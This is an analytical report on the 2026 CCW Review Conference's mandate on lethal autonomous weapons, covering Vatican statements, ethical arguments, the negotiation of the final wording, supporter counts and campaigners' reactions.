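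Other writers focus on where armies use the technology. Zoë Marriage, a professor of security at SOAS in London, argues in *AI warfare and power* that errors fall disproportionately on people with the least political leverage. Owuamanam (2026), a Jesuit and aid worker with experience in the Global South, expects automated force to fall hardest on those least able to build or resist it (*The machines must not choose who dies*). That is plausible, but it would be true of most advanced weapons. Even software with identical error rates for every group would harm poor countries more if armies used it mainly there. Better training data could reduce bias in the software, but it would not change where armies choose to fight.

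The human rights argument is strongest outside war, where the law of armed conflict does not apply. Before shooting, a police officer has to assess whether the person is about to kill or seriously injure someone, and whether a warning or an arrest would be enough. A drone that targets anyone who matches a stored pattern attacks without either assessment. Police use of such a weapon against people would almost certainly violate the right to life under existing law, and a new rule would mainly make that explicit before anyone tried it. Since a CCW protocol would hardly cover such use, an official who cares most about policing and borders has good reason to want a treaty with a wider scope.

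### The Pope's warning

Pope Leo XIV spoke to AI researchers and other experts whom the Vatican had brought together for a meeting promoted by the Pontifical Academy for Life. The Vatican published the address as *Partecipanti all'Incontro promosso dalla Pontificia Accademia per la Vita (30 ottobre 2026)*. Much of it did not concern weapons. Associated Press' *Pope says 'most urgent' challenge facing AI race is need for institutional* (2026) led with the need for international institutions that could put ethical principles into practice.

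Silverman (2026), in *Pope Leo says AI ‘must be disarmed’ ahead of weapons talks*, reported for Newsweek that Leo said artificial intelligence "must be 'disarmed'" and encouraged the states meeting in Geneva "to take concrete steps toward banning lethal autonomous weapons". His reason was that decisions about human life, freedom and the use of force must stay under effective, informed and responsible human oversight. Leo also said that a reliable system is worth more than a very powerful one whose consequences nobody can adequately foresee or control. He was speaking about AI in general, but this is close to the argument for banning unpredictable weapons.

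Leo's request was vaguer about procedure than the campaigners', and the ban he sought was broader. "Concrete steps" could mean a negotiating mandate, but a government could also claim that agreeing to more talks was a concrete step. Leo spoke of banning lethal autonomous weapons in general, without the campaigners' two tiers.

The Holy See was more precise in a position paper it submitted to the conference. According to Catholic Culture's *Holy See articulates position on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, the Holy See repeated an earlier call for a moratorium on developing and using these weapons. It also asked for a specific prohibition on those that target people "or whose use can be expected to cause accidental human casualties". That last condition is much stricter than the present rule of proportionality, which allows some expected civilian deaths. Under the Holy See's wording, an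 army could not send an autonomous drone after trucks, however valuable, on a road with some civilian traffic. It could presumably keep an automatic anti-missile system on a warship in open water, at least once the moratorium ended.

The paper also describes a danger that the human rights argument does not cover. It warns that the algorithms of opposing sides could interact in unforeseen ways and set off a rapid, uncontrollable escalation. Each side might test its own weapons carefully but still be unable to test them against the other's.

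The Vatican had raised similar concerns since at least 2024, when Pope Francis told G7 leaders that a machine should never be entrusted with the decision to take a human life. Leo recalled that speech in October. In his message for the World Day of Peace, published in December 2025 and reported by GMA Network, Leo said political and military leaders were shirking responsibility as they "delegated" decisions about life and death to machines. He called this a betrayal of the principles of humanism that protect every civilisation. In February 2026 the Holy See told the Conference on Disarmament, a separate UN forum in Geneva, that weaponised AI was a chief driver of a moral crisis. Crux, a Catholic news site, contrasted this with a January memo by the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, setting out plans to speed up military AI.

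Leo gave the subject more weight in May. National Catholic Reporter's *Pope Leo warns against AI war, tells students they are not algorithm* (2026) reports that he told students in Rome that AI must not "remove responsibility from human choices" and named the wars in Ukraine, Gaza, Lebanon and Iran. Eleven days later he presented his first encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas*. Encyclicals are among the most authoritative documents a pope can issue. In his speech at the launch, Leo XIV (2026) said he had listened to scientists, political leaders, parents and teachers, and had also heard "very troubling voices" about increasingly autonomous weapons. JURIST's *Pope Leo XIV urges regulation of AI weapons* quotes the rest of his warning, that such weapons are "practically beyond human reach to govern effectively".

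In May, Leo appealed for rules more than for a ban, asking that responsibility be clearly defined at every stage, from those who design a system to those who rely on it. Human Rights Watch's *Vatican urges strict regulation of artificial intelligence in war* (2026) reported this with approval. By October he was asking for steps towards a ban. The Holy See had already called for a moratorium, so this was probably a change of emphasis as the conference approached. The campaign also had religious allies outside Catholicism. Human Rights Watch points to a 2023 statement in which Christian, Buddhist and Muslim groups called for united action against killer robots.

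In a part of the October address that is hard to reconcile with the rest, Leo rejected proposals to give AI systems rights or legal personhood, saying, "Machines are tools, not persons." Perfil's *León XIV alertó sobre el poder de los agentes de IA* (2026) adds his explanation that these systems have no experiences and no body, and feel neither joy nor pain. But if a drone is only a tool, then only the person who launches it decides anything. Opponents of a treaty say much the same when they argue that people remain responsible for whatever their weapons do.

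Leo could answer that this is exactly the danger. A commander who launches a drone to attack whatever soldiers it finds has not decided that any particular soldier should die, and the drone cannot decide that either. When it kills someone, nobody has fully made the decision, and everyone involved can blame the machine. Leo raised a similar worry about legal personhood, which could leave people who are harmed "to confront a faceless entity".

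### Does it wrong a person to be killed by a machine?

The dignity argument goes further, holding that killing people by machine wrongs them even if they are soldiers, the law permits the attack and the software makes no mistake. Someone who kills a person owes that person at least the recognition that a human life is at stake, and only a being that understands what death means can give it. When a drone selects a soldier by itself, the commander has not considered that soldier and the software cannot, so the soldier dies without anyone having recognised him as a person. Nass (2026) put the central premise in religious terms during the conference, arguing in *Machines must never decide over life and death* that a machine with neither conscience nor any understanding of human dignity should not hold the power to kill.

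George Orwell's essay *Looking Back on the Spanish War* illustrates what a machine would leave out. Orwell was lying in wait near the enemy trenches when a soldier ran along the parapet, half dressed and holding up his trousers with both hands. A drone looking for soldiers would have identified him as one. Orwell could lawfully have shot him but did not, because someone holding up his trousers looked too much like a fellow human being.

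The main objection is that people killed in war have never had this kind of recognition. A gunner shelling a position twenty kilometres away does not consider the men in it one by one, and neither does a bomber crew at night. A landmine kills whoever steps on it. If these deaths do not violate the victims' dignity, it is hard to see why a death caused by a drone should. If they do, dignity counts against much of modern warfare and gives no special reason to ban autonomous weapons. A soldier might also reasonably not care whether a person or a machine kills him. Most people living in a street under fire would choose a machine that seldom hits the wrong house over a human gunner who often does. People sometimes show mercy, but they also kill out of anger or revenge, which a machine does not.

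Defenders can reply that when a gunner shells a place, someone has judged that the enemy is there and that the attack is justified at that time, whereas a drone that searches for hours may kill people nobody knew about at launch. This difference is real, but it shrinks if the drone searches one known position for five minutes. Landmines help the critics less than they might think, because most states have banned anti-personnel mines. They did so mainly because of the mines' indiscriminate effects on civilians, but someone convinced by the dignity argument can consistently object to mines too.

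Another reply is that a society that lets software choose whom to kill loses something, even if the people it kills would not have noticed the difference. The US Catholic bishops' conference, USCCB (2026), holds that these weapons harm "soldiers, civilians, and leaders alike" because they make our own actions less human. This argument does not depend on what the victim would prefer, but the comparison with artillery still applies, since artillery also lets people kill at a distance without seeing what they have done.

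The dignity argument seems most convincing where a person has a claim to individual judgement, and least convincing in an ordinary battle between armies, where no one is obliged to decide separately about each enemy soldier. A soldier who is wounded or trying to surrender is entitled to have someone notice this. A suspect facing the police is also entitled to individual judgement, because the state may not kill people merely for belonging to a category. In these cases existing law supports the dignity argument. In an attack on able-bodied soldiers who are still fighting, the argument lacks that support, and a government that does not already share the moral view behind it has little reason to be persuaded.

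Engineers could in principle answer objections about errors, missing records or bias by building better weapons, and a treaty based on those objections could allow the improved versions. No improvement would answer the dignity argument, so it supports a permanent ban on weapons that target people. It gives much less support to limits on weapons that attack only objects, so campaigners for those limits have to rely on the danger to anyone nearby. The GGE's draft lacked a ban on targeting people. *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (2026), published on the ICRC's law blog, returned to that ban after the conference.

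## What did the conference decide, and how did it get there?

The conference told the GGE to write an instrument on autonomous weapons by 2028 and to recommend whether it should be binding. Most governments had been ready to negotiate a protocol. During the week they gave up the word "protocol", and early on Saturday they also gave up "prohibitions and restrictions" and "negotiate".

### The rival proposals

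In October seven countries (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) proposed that the GGE meet for 25 days in 2027 and deliver a draft protocol that year. They repeated the proposal in a working paper dated 13 November, arguing that states should settle their remaining differences in negotiations instead of holding the same discussion again. Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, explained the urgency in ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026): "Technology is moving faster than diplomacy."

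Another proposal gave the GGE two years to write a binding protocol. Some reports credit it to the conference's chair and others to Peru. Løvold (2026), in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*, explains that Peru's ambassador, Elmer Schialer, published the draft on 23 October as the designated chair of Main Committee II. The proposal therefore came from a committee chair who is Peruvian, not from the conference's president, the Swiss ambassador Julien Thöni. Schialer and Thöni began consulting other missions about it privately on 28 October.

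In a working paper of 4 November, the United States proposed its own plan for a non-binding text, which governments could update as technology changed and apply without waiting for ratification. The GGE would have had five years, with a first version due by the end of 2029 and a report to the next Review Conference in 2031.

Britain, France and Germany proposed negotiations that would leave the legal force of the result open, according to a Reuters report summarised in Semblen's *UN Geneva talks on autonomous weapons rules*, a digest of press coverage. France and Germany had joined the 42-state statement of September 2025, which is quoted in Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). That statement referred only to "negotiations of an instrument" and did not specify a binding one, so the new proposal was not necessarily a retreat for them.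 Britain, which had not joined the statement, had moved slightly towards the other two.

| Proposal | What the GGE would produce | Deadline | Meeting days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven states | Binding protocol | Draft in 2027 | 25 in 2027 |
| Schialer, as committee chair | Binding protocol | Draft in 2028 | 15 a year |
| Britain, France and Germany | Instrument, legal force left open | Not reported | Not reported |
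| United States | Non-binding text | First version by end of 2029, report in 2031 | 10 a year |
| Decision adopted | Instrument, legal force left open | Report in 2028 | 10 a year |

The decision combines Schialer's deadline with the American number of meeting days. On legal force it is closest to the three European governments.

### A week without an agenda

Before the conference opened, diplomats expected a dispute over who could speak. Løvold (2026), in *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty*, reported on Sunday 15 November that Russia would probably object to the long-standing practice of letting observer organisations speak. The dispute was mainly about whether and when the European Union could do so. The EU is only an observer, although its member states are parties to the treaty.

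Russia objected to the agenda on Monday, and the dispute disrupted the opening day, as Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026) reported. CCW conferences make all decisions by consensus, so one objection was enough to leave this one without an agenda. The organisers cancelled some of the formal meetings. On the afternoon of Friday, the last scheduled day, Euronews' *Russia stalls UN bid to regulate AI 'killer robots' as deadline looms* (2026) reported that Russia was still holding up the talks.

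Delegates carried on in informal meetings. They did this to get around Russia's veto, according to a Politico report cited by Stanciuc (2026) in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*. The meetings let them talk, but they still had to bring any agreement back to the conference, where Russia could object again. Politico also reported that Russia had kept the EU and other observers out.

The informal meetings also make it harder to establish who objected to what. The September talks have public transcripts, but delegates negotiated the November decision behind closed doors, and the final document does not name the states that objected. The most detailed account comes from Magnus Løvold's newsletter, published by Lex International, an advocacy group critical of the outcome. Politico's reporting relies partly on unnamed diplomats. Both accounts describe Russia as the main obstacle, but neither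 gives its side in any detail.

### From "negotiate" to "elaborate"

Early in the week a clear majority backed Schialer's proposal, and about a dozen states supported the seven countries' one-year deadline. Løvold describes what happened to the wording after that in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026).

By Thursday evening delegates had put all the operative parts of Schialer's text in square brackets, which mark wording that not everyone accepts. Someone had proposed replacing "negotiate" with "consider and formulate". The GGE's 2023 mandate had used the same verbs, so the change would have given the group the same task it had just finished. The draft also now included "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol". Delegates had added a sentence under which the new text would mostly clarify or codify existing law, with new rules only "where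 necessary".

On Friday afternoon a compromise text proposed negotiating a "framework protocol". Few people seemed to know what that meant, since the CCW is already a framework to which states attach protocols. During the night the wording changed back to "protocol", then to an instrument with both binding and non-binding provisions "with the presumption of a protocol", and then to the same instrument without that presumption. According to Politico, France had asked for a "hybrid document" of this kind.

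Under the draft on screen at about two in the morning, states would negotiate an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". The draft no longer promised a treaty, but Russia reportedly objected to both "negotiate" and "including prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three, the latter phrase was gone and "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate". The negotiators announced a deal at about half past four, and the conference ended just before five, according to the Guardian report relayed in Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026).

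Løvold blames both Russia and the United States in the headline, but names only Russia in describing the final objection. Two EU diplomats told Politico that Britain, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel had also resisted binding rules during the week, alongside the United States. Even if Russia had accepted the word "negotiate" at two o'clock, the majority would still not have had a mandate for a treaty.

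A Brazilian diplomat told Politico that treaty supporters such as Ireland, Brazil, Belgium and Austria agreed to this because they feared leaving empty-handed, as Stanciuc reports. The fear was realistic because the GGE's mandate ended in 2026. If the conference had decided nothing, the CCW would have entered 2027 with no working group on autonomous weapons. The parties could have tried again at their annual meeting in November 2027, but they would have lost a year and faced the same opponents.

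Russia had the stronger position as time ran out, because a government that does not want a treaty can accept a failed conference much more easily than one that does. Its head of delegation reportedly insisted that Moscow had given no instructions to agree to negotiations of any kind. Delegates suspected a familiar tactic, in which negotiators point to limits set at home to make the other side concede. Even if they were right, the majority had no way to get new instructions from Moscow before morning.

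Supporters kept some of what they wanted by giving way. The Jerusalem Post's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* reports that a diplomat who attended told Reuters the military powers had obstructed a protocol but had not ruled one out, and that the new mandate was at least short. The United States had wanted advance agreement that the text would be non-binding and five years to work on it, but it got neither. Løvold's conclusion that Russia and the United States "got what they had sought" therefore fits Russia better, at least on the wording of the last night.

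### The mandate, clause by clause

The decision is in the conference's final document, CCW/CONF.VII/11. The press report that follows it most closely is 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), a Japanese news report based on the adopted version on the UN disarmament office's website.

The GGE is to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". The word "elaborate" does not rule out a treaty, though Russia evidently thought it weaker than "negotiate", as did most of the press. In 2019 the General Assembly set up a committee to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, and in 2024 the Assembly adopted the resulting binding treaty. But that committee's mandate specified a convention, while the GGE's leaves the nature of the instrument open. Supporters therefore probably lost more by giving up "protocol" than by giving up "negotiate".

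The instrument is meant to set out which principles and requirements of international humanitarian law apply to autonomous weapons, and how states should put them into practice. To do this, the GGE will consider how existing law applies, what measures would help states comply, and whether they need to codify and develop the law. For the drone that searches for military trucks, the GGE might explain that existing law requires a commander to call off the attack if civilians move into the search area. To help states comply, it might recommend testing the software on the kind of terrain where the army will use it. A ban on drones that search for soldiers would develop the law, and the GGE is free to conclude that no such development is necessary.

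The GGE will start from its own September report, whose "elements" the conference formally endorsed. Under these elements, states should keep the weapons under a responsible human chain of command, one of the provisions Human Rights Watch had wanted to save. States should also adopt safeguards against biased data and against automation bias, people's tendency to trust a machine's judgement too readily. The ICRC pointed out in a working paper for the conference that the GGE had not agreed on the content of any prohibitions or limits and had mostly confirmed general principles of law. The GGE therefore has plenty of agreed material on precautions but little on bans. By including the phrase "prohibitions and restrictions", the conference would have instructed it to fill that gap.

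The GGE will also recommend the instrument's legal status and form, including whether the parties should adopt it as a binding protocol. The decision names a binding protocol as a possible outcome but does not commit anyone to one. Stanciuc repeats Politico's misleading statement that the decision does not mention a legally binding instrument.

The GGE must work and adopt its report by consensus, and the parties will then decide by consensus what to do with it. A state that opposes a treaty can therefore block a rule while the GGE is drafting it, a recommendation that the rules should be binding, and the protocol itself when it reaches the parties. Supporters have the same power, so if the United States proposes in 2028 that the GGE recommend voluntary guidelines, Austria can block the proposal. Such a dispute would most likely produce a report that lists both options or recommends neither,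 and the parties would then have to settle the question themselves, again by consensus.

The GGE will meet in Geneva for ten days a year. Its 2027 sessions will run from 1 to 5 March and from 30 August to 3 September. Its chair will brief the parties at their meeting of 10 to 12 November 2027, and the group's report is due at their 2028 meeting. Ten days of meetings will cost an estimated $348,700. The parties also created one full-time post in the small unit that supports the treaty, because they expect more work.

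Under this timetable the GGE has twenty days to produce a complete text, compared with thirty in Schialer's proposal. This is still possible, because delegates can do a lot of work between sessions, as they did on the rolling text. But the shorter time makes delay more effective, since a dispute like the one over observers could take two or three days, about a quarter of a year's meetings.

In October, Egypt had called for negotiations with a fixed end date, and Norway for a strong mandate covering prohibitions and regulations. The conference set a date for a report but not for a treaty, and its text did not include the prohibitions Norway wanted.

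### What the conference left undone

The parties were also due to review the rest of the treaty, including its older protocols, but could not formally do so. 日本時事新聞 reports that they failed to adopt the agenda or the rules of procedure, and that they dropped the final declaration's preamble because they could not agree on it.

None of this decided the future of autonomous weapons, and most press reports left it out. But the next Review Conference is not due until 2031, so ten years will probably pass between full reviews of the treaty. The parties can still raise problems with the older protocols at their annual meetings.

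The failure to adopt rules of procedure could also affect the GGE's work. If Russia or another state again objects to observers speaking, the parties can rely only on existing practice, which Russia challenged in November. Observers matter to the drafting. The ICRC, for example, played a part in the compromise over "lethal".

### How many states wanted a treaty?

Reports of the conference give several figures for the treaty's supporters. The figures are not estimates of the same thing.

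The count of 98 states supporting a binding instrument comes from Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, published at the midpoint of the conference. The campaign wants such an instrument, so it has an interest in a high number. If all 98 were parties to the CCW, they made up about three quarters of its members.

Other reports give similar figures. Reuters reported that around 100 countries backed binding rules, and The Brussels Times' *UN reaches agreement at conference on 'killer robots'* (2026), which draws on the Belgian news agency Belga, put the number at nearly 100. Both may be rounding the campaign's number. The Guardian's "more than 100", as Bot Mutiny relays it, may include states that declared their support later in the week. The Agence France-Presse report in The New Indian Express, *Countries open path towards 'killer robots'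 pact* (2026), refers only to a majority.

The "more than 120" figure is older and broader. Stop Killer Robots used it for countries that had indicated support for a binding treaty by August 2026, whether or not they took part in the conference. It almost certainly includes states outside the CCW, because the CCW has only 128 parties and at least seven of them resisted binding rules in November. A government can also support a treaty in principle without pressing for it in negotiations over a mandate.

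The campaign's smaller figure of 76, from September, is the number of states willing to negotiate on the basis of the GGE's text, though not necessarily towards a binding result. Some of these states may therefore want less than the 98 did. Only about a dozen supported finishing within a year, as Stop Killer Robots had asked.

The largest figure, 163, is the number of states that voted for a resolution on 29 October in the First Committee of the UN General Assembly, where all UN members discuss disarmament. Stop Killer Robots' headline was *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. Five states voted against, and nine, including China, abstained. The resolution called on the CCW's parties to "advance to negotiations on an instrument", again without specifying a binding one. At least 35 of the 163 were not parties to the CCW, so they had no vote on what it decided.

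The October 2026 vote shows that governments had become readier to negotiate, as more states voted for the resolution than for a weaker one a year earlier. The committee had passed the 2025 resolution by 156 votes to five, with eight abstentions, as Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025) recorded. In it, the UN General Assembly only asked the parties to work towards completing the elements "with a view to future negotiations".

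The October vote is weak evidence that 163 governments wanted a treaty. Britain, South Korea, Japan and Turkey did not vote against the resolution, yet two EU diplomats named all four among the states that resisted binding rules three weeks later. The five states that voted against it were the United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea. All except North Korea are parties to the CCW, so any one of those four could have blocked a treaty mandate alone.

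## What did campaigners and the Red Cross say about the outcome?

Stop Killer Robots, Human Rights Watch and the ICRC had asked for a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty, and all three criticised the conference for not adopting that mandate. Lex International, the Future of Life Institute and Action on Armed Violence were also critical, and the groups broadly agreed that the mandate was too weak. Some also blamed a few governments or warned that delay would lead to deaths. Several campaigners had argued for years that the CCW could not produce a treaty. There is good evidence that the mandate is weak, but the other claims need qualifying.

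### The statements

On 21 November, the day the conference closed, Stop Killer Robots lamented a "watered-down mandate", according to the Associated Press story on ABC News. Ziegler lists the coalition among the groups that found the outcome disappointing and called it the lowest common denominator. *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* (Deen, 2026) quotes the coalition's executive director, Nicole van Rooijen, as saying that delaying a binding instrument "puts civilians and humanity at risk". This response is milder than the coalition's August briefing, which said that nothing less than a move to treaty negotiations was acceptable. Taken literally, that standard would make the decision unacceptable. Van Rooijen's word "delaying" suggests that a treaty is still coming.

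Verity Coyle, deputy director for arms at Human Rights Watch, called the mandate "disappointing", according to Semblen. In September her organisation had called the November conference the "decisive moment" for starting negotiations. The conference endorsed the GGE's report but did not start negotiations, so Human Rights Watch got only the starting text. Its senior arms adviser, Bonnie Docherty, told the Guardian that autonomous weapons need binding law and that states can negotiate a treaty within 15 months. Bot Mutiny reports that she dismissed the five years the United States had proposed.

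The ICRC (2026) said it regretted that the conference had failed to agree on a "clear and immediate negotiation mandate" for a legally binding instrument. Stanciuc, citing the American broadcaster NPR, writes that the ICRC had asked for binding rules within a year. The ICRC's own paper for the conference set no such deadline, so NPR may have relied on another statement or confused the ICRC's position with that of Stop Killer Robots. Three days after the conference, ICRC president Mirjana Spoljaric told the UN Security Council that no weapon, technology or method of war should put fighting beyond human control (*ICRC president*, 2026).

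Beatrice Fihn, the founder of Lex International, told the Associated Press that the decision amounted to "pushing the can down the road for two more years". Fihn used to lead the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons, which won the 2017 Nobel Peace Prize for its work on a treaty banning those weapons. No nuclear-armed state took part in negotiating that treaty, so Fihn has less reason than most diplomats to think that a weapons treaty must include the great powers from the start.

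The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, works on the risks of powerful technologies, especially AI. Its chair, the MIT physicist and AI researcher Max Tegmark, told the Associated Press that states had agreed it was enough to "just talk about the issue, for the 14th year, while these weapons enable atrocities". In the Guardian's version of the quotation, he also said that "slaughterbots are already here". *Slaughterbots* is a short fictional film from 2017, which the institute helped to make, about tiny drones that recognise people's faces and kill them. The drones at the front in Ukraine are mostly much cruder.

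On 20 November, before there was a final text, Tegmark's colleague Anna Hehir said of the talks that "a minority of states continue to block progress". The result probably did not change Hehir's mind.

Action on Armed Violence is a British charity that records the harm explosive weapons do to civilians. Its director, Overton, wrote the day after the conference that governments had failed to agree binding rules after 13 years of UN talks (Overton (2026), in *Killer Robots and the Failure to Regulate AI Warfare*). This is consistent with Tegmark's "14th year", because the talks began in 2014, which makes 2026 their thirteenth calendar year and 2027 their fourteenth.

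Amnesty International sits on the steering committee of Stop Killer Robots, so the coalition's criticism presumably reflects its view as well.

### How weak is the mandate?

"Watered-down" is accurate if the outcome is compared with Elmer Schialer's October draft, which included a promise of a binding protocol. But the new mandate is stronger than the GGE's previous ones.

The coalition used harsher language after the previous Review Conference. In December 2021, Stop Killer Robots' *Historic opportunity to regulate killer robots fails* described that year's mandate as falling "shockingly short" of what the world needed. The parties had given the GGE one more year, with ten days of meetings, to "elaborate, by consensus, possible measures". The 2026 decision uses the same verb and again provides ten days a year, but it runs for two years and requires the GGE to produce an instrument, which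 is much more definite than "possible measures". The coalition's milder language in 2026 fits the stronger mandate, whether or not the coalition meant it this way.

Fihn and Tegmark did not mention this difference. A group instructed to write an instrument has to present a draft, and its members have to say which sentences they reject. But the GGE had already spent more than two years doing this with its rolling text, and it ended with hardly any agreed prohibitions. If the same governments object to the same sentences in 2027, Fihn will have been right in substance.

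The ICRC's criticism is the most precise, and even a government that likes the mandate would have to accept it. The mandate is unclear about legal force and is not immediate, because it leaves the GGE to recommend in 2028 whether the instrument should be binding.

Docherty's figure of 15 months is realistic for some treaties. She worked on the treaty banning cluster munitions, weapons that scatter many small bombs over a wide area. Governments launched that process in Oslo in February 2007 and adopted the treaty in Dublin 15 months later, in May 2008. The five main conferences took a total of just over twenty days. The GGE will have twenty days, so its meeting time isn't obviously too short for a treaty.

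In Dublin, however, a two-thirds majority could have outvoted the objectors, and the United States, Russia and China had not joined the negotiations. The GGE needs the agreement of all three. Docherty's figure is a good argument against the American plan, because diplomats clearly don't need five years to write a treaty, but it can't be used to estimate how long they need to persuade a government that doesn't want one.

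Campaigners pointed out that most countries supported work towards a new treaty, the Associated Press reports. This is praise for the majority rather than for the text. The Stop Killer Robots coalition had taken a similar line a year earlier, when it welcomed the range of countries behind a paper that Brazil had submitted. Some of those countries had declared a military interest in autonomous weapons, and others were among those most likely to suffer from them. The coalition found it encouraging that the two groups could agree on the need to move forward.

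Human Rights Watch had also given the GGE's report some credit in September, and that report is now the official starting point. Otherwise the campaigners left it to officials to praise the mandate, which is understandable, since welcoming a partial result makes it easier for governments to stop there. But the campaigners' quoted statements leave out that the GGE now has a text to write and a deadline for finishing it.

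### Who was to blame?

The Associated Press reported that activists accused military powers "like Russia and the United States" of blocking stronger language. Activists had made a similar complaint in 2021, when the coalition, then called the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, wrote that a minority including these two countries was using the consensus rule "to hold the majority of states hostage".

At least seven governments resisted binding rules in November: Russia, the United States and the five others that EU diplomats named to Politico. According to Bot Mutiny, The Guardian reported that France and Germany also resisted binding rules and advocated a non-binding agreement.

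This seems too strong for France and Germany. Their proposal with Britain left open whether the outcome would be legally binding, and France later asked for a document with both binding and non-binding parts. Germany, Stanciuc reports, backed an "international instrument" rather than a binding protocol. Both governments were willing to go without a promise of a treaty, but that doesn't mean they opposed one. The Guardian also reports that European and NATO states said they supported or were open to a new protocol, so these governments are hard to divide into two camps.

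Even if France and Germany count as opponents, the nine governments opposed make up about 7 per cent of the 128 parties, so Hehir's "minority of states" is correct. "Russia and the United States" leaves out other opponents. "Military powers" is too broad, because the Guardian lists China among the countries that supported a new protocol or were willing to have one. China had abstained in the General Assembly committee three weeks earlier, and its willingness was never tested on a final treaty text, but it does not seem to have led the resistance.

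The campaigners' main complaint is that the mandate does not promise a binding treaty, but delegates had already given up that promise before Russia's last objections changed the wording again. Russia therefore seems mainly responsible for the final weakening of the text, but it shares responsibility with several American allies for the lack of a treaty commitment.

Diplomats told the Guardian that Russia had deliberately filibustered and had not worked in good faith, whereas the American delegates had looked for a way to reach consensus. Campaigners who name the two countries together miss this difference in conduct, but they have a point on the substance. The United States openly proposed a non-binding text, and it could have blocked the treaty most other delegations wanted even if Russia had been absent.

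Tariq Rauf, a former head of verification and security policy at the International Atomic Energy Agency, also criticised the European Union. Speaking personally, he told Deen that many delegations increasingly see the EU as "disruptive" and "hypocritical" because it speaks up about Ukraine but is relatively silent about Gaza and the attacks on Iran. This may explain why some delegations had little sympathy for the EU in the dispute over who could speak, but not why Russia also objected to the word "negotiate". Rauf, too, says that Russia blocked the opening session.

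Austria, Belgium, Brazil and Ireland, which support a treaty, gave way in the final hours and accepted a result that the coalition had ruled out in its August briefing. In their quoted remarks, campaigners nevertheless criticised the treaty's opponents or states in general, but never these four.

The opponents deserve more of the blame because they decided how much was possible, but the supporters still chose a weak mandate over none. If the four had refused, the conference would have ended without a decision, and states that wanted a treaty would have had more reason to start work on one elsewhere. Campaigners who thought the CCW was hopeless should have wanted them to refuse. The coalition will need these governments in any future negotiation, which is probably reason enough not to criticise them in public.

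Tegmark and Overton spread the blame more widely. Tegmark said that "states have agreed", and Overton wrote of governments in general. They are formally right, because under consensus every party present let the decision pass. But this is a harsh moral judgement on countries that had argued for a treaty all week and could not outvote anyone.

In its expression of regret, the ICRC mentioned the conference but no individual state. It needs access to prisoners and civilians on both sides of a war, so it usually raises criticism of particular governments with them in private. Its silence about Russia and the United States is therefore not evidence that it thinks them blameless.

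### Does delay cost lives?

In warning about civilians, Van Rooijen repeated a point that Guterres and Spoljaric had made in August. In their joint appeal, published by the ICRC, they wrote that a failure to act quickly and decisively "will cost lives". Tegmark went further and said the harm was already happening. Either claim is true only if autonomous weapons kill people whom an earlier treaty would have saved.

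There was little public evidence of such deaths. Al-Monitor (2026) reported in August that, according to experts, there was no confirmed use of fully autonomous weapons to target humans directly. That does not rule out deaths, since a drone that selects a truck or a building can kill the people inside. Activists told the Associated Press in November that drones able to strike independently were in use in a few places but not yet widely.

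Casualty figures for drones in general reveal little about the harm done by autonomous weapons. Deen begins with the spread of "autonomous weapons — particularly drones" in current wars, then cites a UN report that drone attacks in Sudan killed at least 19 people, ten of them children, in one weekend. The figures don't show that software chose the targets. If people piloted those drones, a treaty on autonomous weapons would not have covered the attacks.

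A treaty would also have taken effect slowly. A CCW protocol takes effect six months after twenty states have accepted it, and the most recent one, Protocol V, took effect about three years after its adoption. On Docherty's timetable, states would have adopted a treaty around February 2028, and at Protocol V's pace it would have taken effect in early 2031. If the GGE instead recommends a binding protocol and the parties adopt it in November 2028, it would take effect in late 2031, about nine months later. Even then, Russia would be unlikely to join.

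Few lives probably depend on the delay itself. The larger risk is that 2028 will end without a treaty, which would make the loss permanent rather than a matter of months. Van Rooijen's statement would be stronger if it were about that risk.

The joint appeal makes a better argument for hurrying. It warns that future generations could inherit a world without specific rules, where the protections of humanitarian law wear away and it is harder to establish who is responsible for errors. This argument holds however many people autonomous weapons kill in the next few years, because an army that has bought thousands of such drones and trained its units to rely on them will resist limits more than one that is still testing them. On this argument, two years matter a lot if armies are buying quickly, even though a treaty signed in 2027 would have saved few people by 2028.

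### Can the CCW deliver a treaty?

In December 2021, after that year's Review Conference, Coyle, then a senior adviser at Amnesty International, said the CCW had "once again demonstrated its inability to make meaningful progress". Coyle called on committed states to lead a process outside it, as others had done for landmines and cluster munitions. Richard Moyes, then the coordinator of Stop Killer Robots, also wanted the majority of states to take the lead. In November 2025 the coalition still pointed to the CCW's long-standing difficulty in reaching consensus on bold action.

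Coyle's use of "disappointing" in 2026 and Fihn's complaint about two more years were each about one decision. The campaigners had mostly formed their broader judgement of the CCW before the conference began.

Coyle was too pessimistic about what the CCW could draft. Since 2021, the GGE has adopted a report that Human Rights Watch, now Coyle's employer, accepted as a basis for negotiations and considers meaningful progress. Coyle's pessimism about binding law has so far proved right.

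The Guardian overstates the case against the CCW. It reports that the CCW has passed no new laws regulating weapons in the past 30 years, according to Bot Mutiny. But in 2003 the parties adopted Protocol V, which sets binding rules on munitions left unexploded after a war. The claim is true only if "regulating weapons" excludes rules on clearing unexploded munitions.

Protocol V is also an encouraging precedent for the new mandate, because it shows that an open mandate can lead to a treaty even when decisions require consensus. In December 2002 the parties told a working group "to negotiate an instrument", without specifying that it would be binding. They adopted a binding protocol less than a year later.

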